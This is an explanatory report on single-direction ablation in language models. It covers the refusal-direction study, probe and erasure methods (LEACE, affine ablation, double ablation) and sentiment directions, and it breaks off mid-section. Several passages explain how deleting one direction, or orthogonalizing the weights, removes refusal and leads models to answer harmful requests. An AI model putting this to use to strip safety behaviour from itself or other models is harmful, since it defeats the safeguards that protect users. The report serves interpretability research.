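# Which language model behaviours besides refusal can be removed by ablating a single direction

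## What is single-direction ablation, and what did it show about refusal?

Single-direction ablation is a technique from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A language model's internal state can vary along thousands of directions. A researcher picks one, removes the state's component along it while the model runs, and observes how the output changes. If some behaviour disappears and little else does, that is evidence that the behaviour depended on that direction.

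Refusal is the standard example of single-direction ablation. Developers fine-tune chat models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that deleting one direction stops most refusals in 13 such models, with little loss of other abilities. Chat models also flatter their users, hedge, keep up a persona, write in a cheerful or gloomy tone, and assert things that are true or false. Whether one deletion would remove those behaviours as well depends a good deal on exactly what the deletion involves.

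### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens' vectors, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. Both take the current vector as input and add their output to it, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

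An activation is the vector in the residual stream at a given layer and token. Its individual numbers have no special significance, because rotating the whole space, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions. A direction is a unit vector r, and the dot product r·h measures how much of it an activation h contains. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) formulates this as the claim that a property corresponds, at least approximately, to a single direction, such that r·h rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property in the text. The assumption could easily hold for one property and fail for another.

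Researchers usually find a candidate for r by taking the difference in means. They run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that do not, average each group's activations at a chosen layer, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the averages were (4, 5) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4). Its length, 5, is the distance between the two averages, and dividing by it gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

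This method yields a single vector at a single layer, as *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) points out, so it misses whatever happens to the concept in the surrounding layers. The vector also includes every average difference between the two groups of texts. If the flattering answers in a sample are longer than the blunt ones, the "flattery" direction will also include length.

Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, and take the direction along which it classifies best. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the directions that best detect a concept with those that best change the output, testing truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best direction for detecting the concept was never the best for changing the output, and the latter lay closer to the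 difference in means. The separation held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Their experiments pushed activations along directions and did not delete any, but the finding is still a reason not to infer from a probe's high accuracy that deleting its direction will change the behaviour.

### Deleting a direction

Directional ablation replaces every activation h by

h′ = h − (r·h) r

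If the activation is h = (2, 1) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 times r, which is (1.2, 1.6), leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The component of h′ along r is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Ablation keeps the part of h at right angles to r, and it doesn't change an activation that has no component along r.

In a real model, this removes only one dimension out of thousands, but other information may well lie partly along r, in which case the deletion damages it too. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the stream has to carry a lot of information in relatively few dimensions.

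A deletion at one layer may also not last. If a researcher zeroes the component along r after layer 10, layer 11 can add it back through its own output. Attention heads can also copy the component from earlier tokens where it wasn't removed. Arditi and colleagues therefore apply the projection at all layers and token positions, so that the model can never represent the direction.

One can get the same effect by a permanent change to the weights, which goes by the name of weight orthogonalization. Whatever a component adds to the residual stream has the form Wt, where W is the component's output matrix and t is some internal vector. The edit is

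W′ = W − r rᵀW

The columns of W are vectors in the same space as h, and the formula removes the part of each column that lies along r, just as ablation does to an activation. For example, a column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). The component's output is a weighted sum of these columns, so it has no part along r either.

That the edit matches ablation exactly takes one line of algebra. Ablating just after the component has added its output gives

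(h + Wt) − r rᵀ(h + Wt) = (h − r rᵀh) + (W − r rᵀW) t

If all earlier contributions are free of r, then rᵀh = 0, and the right-hand side is h + W′t. The embedding is the earliest contribution, so the edit has to include it, and the same argument then applies to each layer in turn. The argument holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream, including bias terms. If it does, any result about ablation during a run also applies to the edited model, and vice versa.

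An edit to a single component is a much weaker intervention, because the rest of the network may compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe attention heads that normally play no part in a task but perform it when a researcher disables the head that usually does. In one case they cite, the backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. Removing r everywhere prevents the network from compensating along r, but it could still compensate along another direction, which will matter for behaviours with more than one internal route.

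### Ablation, steering and replacement

Papers often use "intervening on a direction" for quite different operations. Ablation sets the component along r to zero. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of r, whatever the component was before. Replacement sets the component to its value in another run of the model, on another text. The toy example shows how much the results differ when the steering vector is the full difference in means, (3, 4), subtracted once, and the replacement value is 5, taken from another run.

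| Operation | Formula | Component along r, if it was 2 | Component along r, if it was 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (r·h) r | 0 | 0 |
| Steering | h − 5r | −3 | −5 |
| Replacement | h + (5 − r·h) r | 5 | 5 |

Steering drives the component to −3 or −5, values that the model may never produce on its own. If subtracting a "flattery" vector stops the flattery, the model may still not have been using that direction to flatter. Steering therefore shows that a direction is *sufficient* to change a behaviour, but not whether it is *necessary* for the behaviour to occur.

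Replacement is more complicated because it can test either sufficiency or necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda, who call it activation patching, stress that the order of the two runs matters. Copying activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour, while copying in the opposite order tests whether the behaviour needs them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a version for a single direction, in which the researcher sets the projection on that direction to a value typical of the opposite class of examples. Even when replacement tests necessity, the result depends on the pair of texts used. For example, copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" shows which parts of the model handle the landmark, but it doesn't reveal parts that treat both sentences alike, such as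 those that register the language as English.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives the exact difference between replacement and ablation for an idealized model where several components add their contributions along fixed directions. Replacing a contribution shifts the output in proportion to the difference between its levels in the two runs, while ablating it shifts the output in proportion to its absolute level in the current run. Neither quantity bounds the other.

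The gap between replacement and ablation is easiest to see when either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour appears whenever their contributions add up to more than 4, and each contributes 5 on texts that trigger the behaviour and 1 on texts that do not. Copying one of the 5s into a run on a non-triggering text raises the sum to 6, so the behaviour appears and the component looks all-important. Deleting one of the 5s from a run on a triggering text leaves a sum of 5, so the behaviour survives and the same component looks dispensable. In such cases, on Khemais's analysis, replacement overstates a component's importance and ablation understates it. The theorems concern the idealized model, and the supporting experiments in this paper use small transformers trained on artificial tasks, so they explain how the two tests can disagree but do not show how often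 they do in large models.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that even if an intervention on one part of a network changes a behaviour, other pathways may be equally capable of producing it. Of the three operations, only ablation directly tests whether a behaviour survives when its direction carries no information. This assumes that setting the component along that direction to zero is the right way to represent "no information", which is open to dispute. People who ask whether a behaviour can be *removed* mostly want to know whether it survives in this sense, and experiments that only steer the model don't answer that.

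*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests both steering and ablation on a behaviour other than refusal, a divergent mode of response in which completions "derail". Adding a single direction was enough to produce derailing. Projecting that direction out at all 80 layers reduced the number of derailed completions, out of 50, from 21 to 9 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most completions but did not stop the derailing. So most of the derailing depended on the direction, but some occurred without it, which an experiment with steering alone would not have shown.

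### What Arditi and colleagues found

The 13 chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, selected one direction, and tested the effects of removing it and adding it.

The researchers first tested ablation on 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and deleting the direction lowered refusal rates in every family. In Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a typical refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%. Since a model might avoid these phrases and still give no harmful answer, a separate classifier judged the content, and the share it rated safe dropped from 97% to 15%. The researchers then tested the effect of adding the direction, using 100 harmless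 requests that the models normally answer. The models began to refuse these too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Deleting the direction removed Llama-3 8B's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The edited model could still easily repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the deletion does not merely block certain words.

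The effect was stronger in some models than in others. When each model was given its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the edited Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to between 4% and 23% of a second set of 159 requests, while the edited Qwen models did so for between 78% and 84%. Arditi and colleagues attributed much of this difference to the Llama-2 models' greater sensitivity to system prompts, but did not fully explain it. Even in the original study, then, the degree to which ablation removed refusal depended on the context in which it was measured.

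Strikingly little else changed when the refusal direction was ablated. Apart from TruthfulQA, which I discuss below, scores on standard benchmarks fell by less than one percent on average.

 The table gives scores before and after the edit on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
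| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

Most of the changes on MMLU and GSM8K are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which lost more than six points in mathematics. Yi 34B also lost a little on two benchmarks. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points, and such a consistent drop is hard to attribute to chance.

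Arditi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark comes close to testing refusal, since it includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model offered reasons why a government might keep such a thing quiet. This fits their explanation, because correcting a loaded question is a bit like declining to answer it. It would fit equally well if the direction represented some general caution about dubious claims as well as refusal, and the benchmark scores can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

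The study also compared ablation with steering. Subtracting the vector suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the direction, but it harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text more. On harmless text that Llama-3 8B had itself written, cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. As in the toy example, the activations for harmless requests have only a small component along the direction, so ablation barely changes them, while subtraction pushes them far outside their usual range.

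This report counts the ablation of refusal or any other behaviour as *clean removal* if the behaviour largely disappears from ordinary generation while other abilities and behaviours stay close to their baseline. Refusal in these models nearly meets that standard, falling short on TruthfulQA.

The refusal result has some limits as a standard. Arditi and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" and leave open what the direction represents, which might be harm or danger rather than refusal. Later work has found several refusal directions, although *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they share a substantial common component. The models Arditi and colleagues tested are also of an older type that starts answering immediately. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) repeated the ablation on four reasoning models,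 which write out a chain of thought before answering. Ablation still made these models comply more often, but less reliably, and typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%.

It is unclear whether refusal is typical of the behaviours that training instils or a special case. There are reasons to expect other behaviours to work like refusal. In the four models Arditi and colleagues checked, the refusal direction was already present before chat fine-tuning, and responded to harmful requests in much the same way as it did afterwards. Fine-tuning seems to have attached refusal to an existing representation, and it might do the same with flattery or hedging. On the other hand, refusal is unusually simple. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that in a chat model without a chain of thought, the choice between refusing and complying falls at the boundary between the prompt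 and the response. A hedge can appear in any sentence, and a persona affects all of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves the question of which behaviours models represent in a simple linear form to future research.

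## How can one tell whether an ablation has removed a behaviour?

Refusal nearly met the standard of clean removal. To meet it for flattery or hedging, an experimenter has to show that the model had the behaviour beforehand and loses it in free generation, on prompts not used to find the direction. Ablating a random direction must not have the same effect, and the model must still write fluently and keep its related abilities. Counting flattering replies before and after the ablation does not test all of these conditions, and most of the experiments described below meet some of them and leave others untested.

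### What an experiment has to show

It is hard to tell whether an ablation has removed a behaviour that the model barely showed beforehand. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had language models rate sentences for moral, grammatical and economic value, found a direction for each, and intervened on it. Intervening on the economic direction had no consistent effect on the economic ratings. The researchers suspect that this was because the ratings reflected economic value too weakly to begin with. In Qwen2.5 7B, their correlation with actual retail prices was only 0.20 before any intervention. The same problem would arise with a chat model that flatters its user in 3 conversations out of 100, since a fall to 1 could easily be luck. Instructing the model to flatter raises the baseline, but the experiment may then measure how well the model follows the instruction.

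Free generation matters because more convenient measures can change even when the model's written replies do not. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability that a reply opens with praise from 0.9 to 0.6. Despite this large drop, a model that always picks the most likely token will open with praise as often as before. If it does open differently, the praise may still appear later in the reply. Ratings on a scale and choices between two prepared answers have the same weakness. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, avoided it by letting models write out their replies and having another model judge whether each one was a refusal. The prompts should also be new, because an effect that depends on incidental features of the original texts, such as their length, may vanish on prompts without those features.

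The random-direction control is needed because almost any interference with a network does some harm. But it is a lenient test, because a random direction in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so deleting it will usually have no noticeable effect. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that most of the probe directions in a set of small sequence models carried tens of times as much variance as a random direction, so deleting them could do more damage simply because it removes more. Jiang therefore added a stricter control, which deletes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe's direction (within 20%). This reduced the models' accuracy on the task by at most 0.4%, so where deleting a probe's direction did damage, the amount of variance removed was not the reason.

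The comparison can also show that a null result is uninformative. In one pretrained model that Jiang tested, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it reduced the model's accuracy by 0.02%, which shows only that the deletion removed very little.

Finally, an ablation can stop a behaviour such as flattery by leaving the model unable to write coherent text. When Marshall and colleagues applied ordinary directional ablation to a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the model wrote strings of numbers and word fragments. A test that only counted occurrences of the behaviour would score this as a perfect removal.

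Deciding which other abilities to check is harder. Cho and colleagues used ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather as controls, and these did not change when they intervened on the moral direction. Ratings of grammar and price changed considerably. They became more accurate, but this is still a side effect, and it would not have shown up in the more distant controls. A test of whether flattery has gone should therefore check warmth, politeness and agreement with users who are right, as well as school mathematics.

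### Behaviour and information

An ablation that passes all of these tests has removed the behaviour, but it may not have removed the information behind it. A model could stop flattering while its activations still represent that the user is hoping for praise. The usual check is to train a new probe on the activations after the ablation. In the experiments on lying discussed later, ablation removes the behaviour but truth probes still work.

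Jiang gives a two-dimensional example. Let y be 1 for texts with some property and 0 for texts without it, and suppose the activation contains y twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses the first coordinate classifies every text correctly. Its direction is r = (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the later layers use the first coordinate, the behaviour stops even though the activation still contains y. The behaviour continues if they use the second, so neither outcome shows whether it needs y.

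Deleting the difference in means gives another result. The average activation is (1, 1) with the property and (0, 0) without it, so the difference is (1, 1) and the direction is r = (1, 1)/√2. The component of h along r is 2y/√2 = √2 y, and

h′ = (y, y) − √2 y × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0)

There is nothing left for a new probe to find or for a later layer to use.

| Direction deleted | What remains of (y, y) | Can a new probe find y? | Behaviour, if later layers use the first coordinate | Behaviour, if they use the second |
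|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, y) | Yes | Stops | Continues |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | No | Stops | Stops |

The second row is a special case of a theorem. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups it has to tell apart have the same mean activation. A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. The losses used to train probes, such as cross-entropy, are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average output. The probe therefore can't do better than it would if every activation were replaced by the mean of its group. If the means are the same, the probe would then receive the same vector every time, and a constant guess is the best it can do. If the means differ, giving the probe a small weight along the difference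 lowers its loss below that of the best constant guess.

When there are two groups, deleting the difference in their means is enough to defeat a linear probe. If δ is that difference and r is the unit vector deleted, the remaining difference is δ − (r·δ) r, which is zero when r points along δ.

The theorem does not rule out every way of detecting the property. Suppose that along some remaining direction, texts with the property have the values −1, −1 and 2 equally often, while texts without it always have the value 0. Both means are 0, so a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a threshold at −0.5 separates two-thirds of the texts with the property from all the texts without it, which classifies five-sixths of the texts correctly if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that linear scores can still rank the two groups differently when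 their means are equal. A language model's layers are nonlinear and could in principle use such a pattern. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

### When a new probe recovers everything

Jiang studied how often real networks behave like the first row of the table, using transformers and several kinds of recurrent network small enough to train from scratch, with four layers and 128 dimensions. Each model learned one of three tasks that require tracking a changing state: whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far, how a series of shuffles has rearranged three objects, or how deeply nested the current bracket is. These tasks are convenient for probing because the correct state is known exactly at every step, but they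 are very different from conversation.

Jiang trained a probe at one layer, deleted its direction, and trained a second probe on what remained. For a transformer on the bracket task, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. For Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on the odd-or-even task, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. In 58 of the 60 trained models, the two probes' accuracies were within 0.02 of each other.

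The models' own performance varied more across tasks. On the bracket task they lost close to a third of their accuracy, although all the information was still there. On the other two tasks they lost at most 4.9%. In most studies, a loss that small would count as evidence that the representation is unimportant.

To test that reading, Jiang removed many directions instead of one, by a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe beats chance or a budget of directions runs out. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the result as a single projection. If r₁, …, rₙ are the deleted directions, at right angles to one another, then

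h′ = h − (r₁·h) r₁ − … − (rₙ·h) rₙ

The control for subspace removal is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Jiang reports the damage as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that is lost. On the odd-or-even and shuffling tasks, removing representations that had looked unimportant caused a loss of between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces caused a loss of at most 0.039.

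Two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, gave a similar result after fine-tuning on the odd-or-even task. Removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions lowered their relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. The erasure was incomplete, since new probes still scored 0.54 and 0.64 against a chance level of 0.50, and Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. The losses also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The comparison was much less clear on the bracket task, because removing 256 random dimensions already lowered Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.42.

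One of the small Mamba models is an exception. Removing 23 directions left a new probe at 0.514, practically at chance, but the model still solved the task. A behaviour can therefore survive losing everything a linear probe can find at one layer. The model may have used a nonlinear trace of the state.

### Why the theorem and the experiment agree

Jiang concludes that single-direction ablation does not test necessity. This seems to contradict the theorem, because whether a count is odd or even is a binary distinction, so ablating one direction should remove all the information a linear probe could use to detect it.

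A new probe still works because Jiang deletes the old probe's weight vector, whereas the theorem concerns the difference in means. If w is the weight vector, scaled to unit length, the deletion changes the difference between the group means from δ to δ − (w·δ) w, which is zero only if w is parallel to δ. Usually it isn't, because a probe gives little weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, even when the group means differ there. In the example, δ is (1, 1) and w is (1, 0), so a difference of (0, 1) remains, and the new probe uses it. Jiang also tried deleting all of a probe's weight directions on tasks with more than two classes, and new probes still worked, again because those directions need not span the differences between the class means.

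The experiment is a serious problem for studies that delete probe directions and a smaller one for studies that delete a difference in means, as the refusal study did. It also fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the direction that best detects a concept is never the one that best changes the output.

The theorem applies only to the layer and texts from which the means were computed. Arditi and colleagues took a direction from one layer and removed it at every layer, but at the other layers the means for harmful and harmless requests may also differ along other directions. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues' procedure for a whole network, called concept scrubbing, works through the layers in order and computes a new erasure at each one from activations that the earlier erasures have already changed.

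For the behaviours in the rest of this report, a successful ablation is therefore more informative than a failed one. If a model stops flattering users and the controls hold, the ablation has removed the behaviour, even if a new probe can still detect a tendency to flatter. But if flattery survives the ablation of a probe's direction, that is only weak evidence that no single direction can remove it, because ablating another, perhaps the difference in means, might have worked.

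### The damage done by deleting too much

Earlier work on amnesic probing warns against deleting many directions, even where one may be too few. Elazar and colleagues introduced the technique in 2021 to test whether a model uses a given kind of linguistic information. They deleted the information with iterative nullspace projection and checked whether the model became worse at predicting words. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on BERT, an older language model, and compared that method with two that delete fewer directions. Mean projection deletes one difference in means for each class. LEACE, from Belrose and colleagues' paper of that name, equalizes the class means with the smallest possible change to the activations.

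The table shows the effect of deleting information about grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. The unmodified model predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
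| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The fall from 94.1% to 8.7% after iterative nullspace projection is no evidence of how much the model depends on grammar, because removing the same number of random directions did even more damage. The two smaller deletions had more modest effects, which their random controls did not reproduce.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then ran a further check that studies of chat models could also use. They gave the damaged model the correct grammatical labels as an extra input, which should repair the damage if the deletion had removed only grammar. Accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after iterative nullspace projection, which had evidently destroyed other things. For flattery, one could set the component along the direction to its average value in flattering texts and see whether this restores normal flattery or only changes the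 general tone.

Two methods can erase the same information but do different amounts of damage to a model. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA 7B scored 0.69 both before the intervention and after a random erasure of the same size. Its score rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an earlier method that also equalizes the means. They point out that they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech if they had used only the earlier method.

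LEACE and directional ablation differ in how they treat everything correlated with the component they delete. LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the part that distinguishes the classes, and then undoes the rescaling. This preserves more of the original variation than an orthogonal projection, which is what directional ablation uses. When a model gets worse at something after directional ablation, part of the loss may therefore come from the method rather than from removing the intended behaviour.

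### When zero is the wrong value

An ablation can also fail even when the direction is right. Setting the component along r to zero makes sense if zero is its value when the behaviour is absent. Marshall and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect this. Activations typically lie far from the origin, and most behaviours are usually present in a network to some degree.

In the example from the previous section, the average activation was (4, 5) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, and the direction was r = (0.6, 0.8). The component of the neutral average along r is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Ordinary ablation sends every component to 0, which is 1.4 below neutral. It even moves the neutral average itself, from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), so it disturbs texts that never had the behaviour. The correction is to set the component to its neutral value:

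h′ = h − (r·h) r + (r·m) r

where m is the average activation without the behaviour. For h = (2, 1), ordinary ablation gave (0.8, −0.6). Adding back 1.4 times r, which is (0.84, 1.12), gives (1.64, 0.52). This is affine ablation, the term "affine" meaning a linear operation plus a constant.

In this example zero lies beyond the neutral value, so ordinary ablation overshoots, much as steering does. Ablation can also fall short. If the component were typically −3 without the behaviour and 2 with it, setting it to zero would cover only two-fifths of the distance, and the behaviour might well continue. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the behaviour doesn't depend on the direction.

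A probe would not detect either mistake, because a component that is the same for every text carries no information, whatever its value. Setting it to 6.4, its average when the behaviour is present, would erase the information just as thoroughly, but the model might then flatter everyone. Removing the behaviour also requires the model to treat every text as neutral along that direction. Consistent with this, Marshall and colleagues found in preliminary attempts that LEACE controlled the model's behaviour no better than the simpler projection, and in many cases worse.

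Evidence that the correction matters in practice is limited. Affine ablation restored coherent text in the recurrent model that had produced gibberish, and the researchers found from the activations that ordinary ablation had been a much stronger intervention in that model than in Llama 2. Zero worked well enough on most transformers in the original refusal study. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) even found that setting parts of image-recognition networks to zero harmed them significantly less than setting those parts to their average value. Many units in such networks are probably inactive most of the time, which would make zero a normal value for them. Because the neutral value can differ between models, it should be measured in each one.

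The effect of measuring activations from the wrong zero point can be calculated exactly only at the final layer. Dang and Ngo (2026) prove in *Centered Ablation* that ablating a direction there adds a fixed pattern to the scores of all possible next tokens. The strength of this pattern depends on the angle between the activation and the direction, measured from zero. Ablation therefore also changes the model's predictions on ordinary text whenever that text's activations have a component along the direction.

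### Reversing a component instead of removing it

In *Value Entanglement*, ordinary ablation did not work, so Cho and colleagues used a stronger method. They tested whether language models confuse different kinds of good, and some clearly did. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. To find out whether the model's representation of morality was interfering with these ratings, the researchers computed a moral direction from 48 descriptions of good actions and 48 of bad ones, and tried to ablate it.

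They first checked the method on moral ratings themselves, which ought to get worse when the moral direction is gone. Ordinary ablation gave no reliable effect. They therefore subtracted the component twice, which they call double ablation:

h′ = h − 2(r·h) r

For h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along r is 2. Subtracting 4r from h gives (−0.4, −2.2), whose component along r is −2, so the operation has reversed the component's sign and left its size unchanged.

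In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, double ablation reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. It also brought grammar ratings closer to human judgements and raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. These changes are good evidence that the moral direction influences all three kinds of rating.

Double ablation removes no moral information, although Cho and colleagues describe it as doing so. Reversing a component twice restores the original activation exactly, so a new probe could match the old one's performance by changing the sign of one weight. A model that gives moral ratings with the component reversed has a false signal rather than no signal. In this respect double ablation is closer to steering, except that the size of the change depends on the activation. The ratings still agreed with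 human ones at 0.68, so the model was presumably getting much of its moral information from other directions.

Cho and colleagues mention in passing that ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, which is their more relevant finding about removal. This result doesn't show that moral judgement has no single direction, because they intervened at one layer at a time, so later layers could have rebuilt the component, and they set it to zero without checking that zero was neutral. They also measured ratings rather than free generation, so it remains open whether either form of ablation would change how the model writes about right and wrong.

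## Can sentiment be removed?

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is. A language model can recognise sentiment, for example by labelling a film review as negative, and can also express it by writing in a gloomy or cheerful tone. The sentiment it recognises can differ from the one it expresses. For example, a customer-service model should recognise that a complaint is angry and still reply calmly. Deleting whatever it uses to detect anger might therefore leave its own tone unchanged.

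Almost all the ablation experiments on sentiment test whether a model can still recognise it. Deleting a direction can remove much of a model's ability to tell good reviews from bad ones, although the loss varies greatly between models and methods. Expressing sentiment is more like refusal, since both concern what the model writes, but there is very little evidence on whether ablation can remove it.

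### Finding a sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, carried out the founding study on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. The largest one they used had 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote template reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is", and recorded the activations at the adjective. They then looked for a sentiment direction in each layer by five methods:

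- the difference in means between positive and negative reviews
- the weights of a probe
- k-means clustering, which sorts the activations into two groups without using labels and takes the line between the groups' centres
- principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that replacing the component along it with its value from an opposite review changes the model's answer as much as possible

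The five directions were similar. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was between 0.73 and 0.99, while none had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. The probe and the difference in means gave almost the same direction. This may be partly because the data consisted of a few dozen adjectives in otherwise identical sentences, which leaves little room for the two to differ.

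The direction also reflects context, not just whether individual words have pleasant meanings. In "Don't doubt it", the component along this direction at "doubt" is negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and positive by the tenth. Across 27 such negations, the sign flipped in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

### What ablation did to recognition

Tigges and colleagues tested the ablation on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews that people had rated. They gave Pythia 2.8B each review, followed by "Review Sentiment:", and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100%.

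They then removed the DAS directions, fitted layer by layer, from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions changed the result by less than 1%. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), gives the same accuracies.

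The model's own answers are good evidence that it needs these directions to classify reviews. But ablation only partly removed recognition. It shrank the gap between the scores of the right and wrong labels by 71%, and the remaining gap kept some answers correct. The experiment also used a separate direction for each layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed refusal with the same direction at every layer. Tigges and colleagues also did not report how the ablated model did on tasks unrelated to sentiment, so the result can't count as clean removal even of recognition.

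### How commas and names come to store sentiment

When Tigges and colleagues ablated the directions only at commas, accuracy fell to 82%. This ablation removed 36% of the above-chance accuracy, almost half of the total loss, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own.

Each token in a transformer can draw only on the tokens before it. By the time a comma appears, the clause is usually complete, and the comma has little meaning of its own, which leaves room in its vector for other information. Attention heads can therefore collect the clause's sentiment at the comma, and later tokens can copy it from there instead of going back to every word. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif.

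In GPT-2 small, two attention heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie" in the template, and a later head reads it from there when the model completes the sentence. Other heads read sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb.

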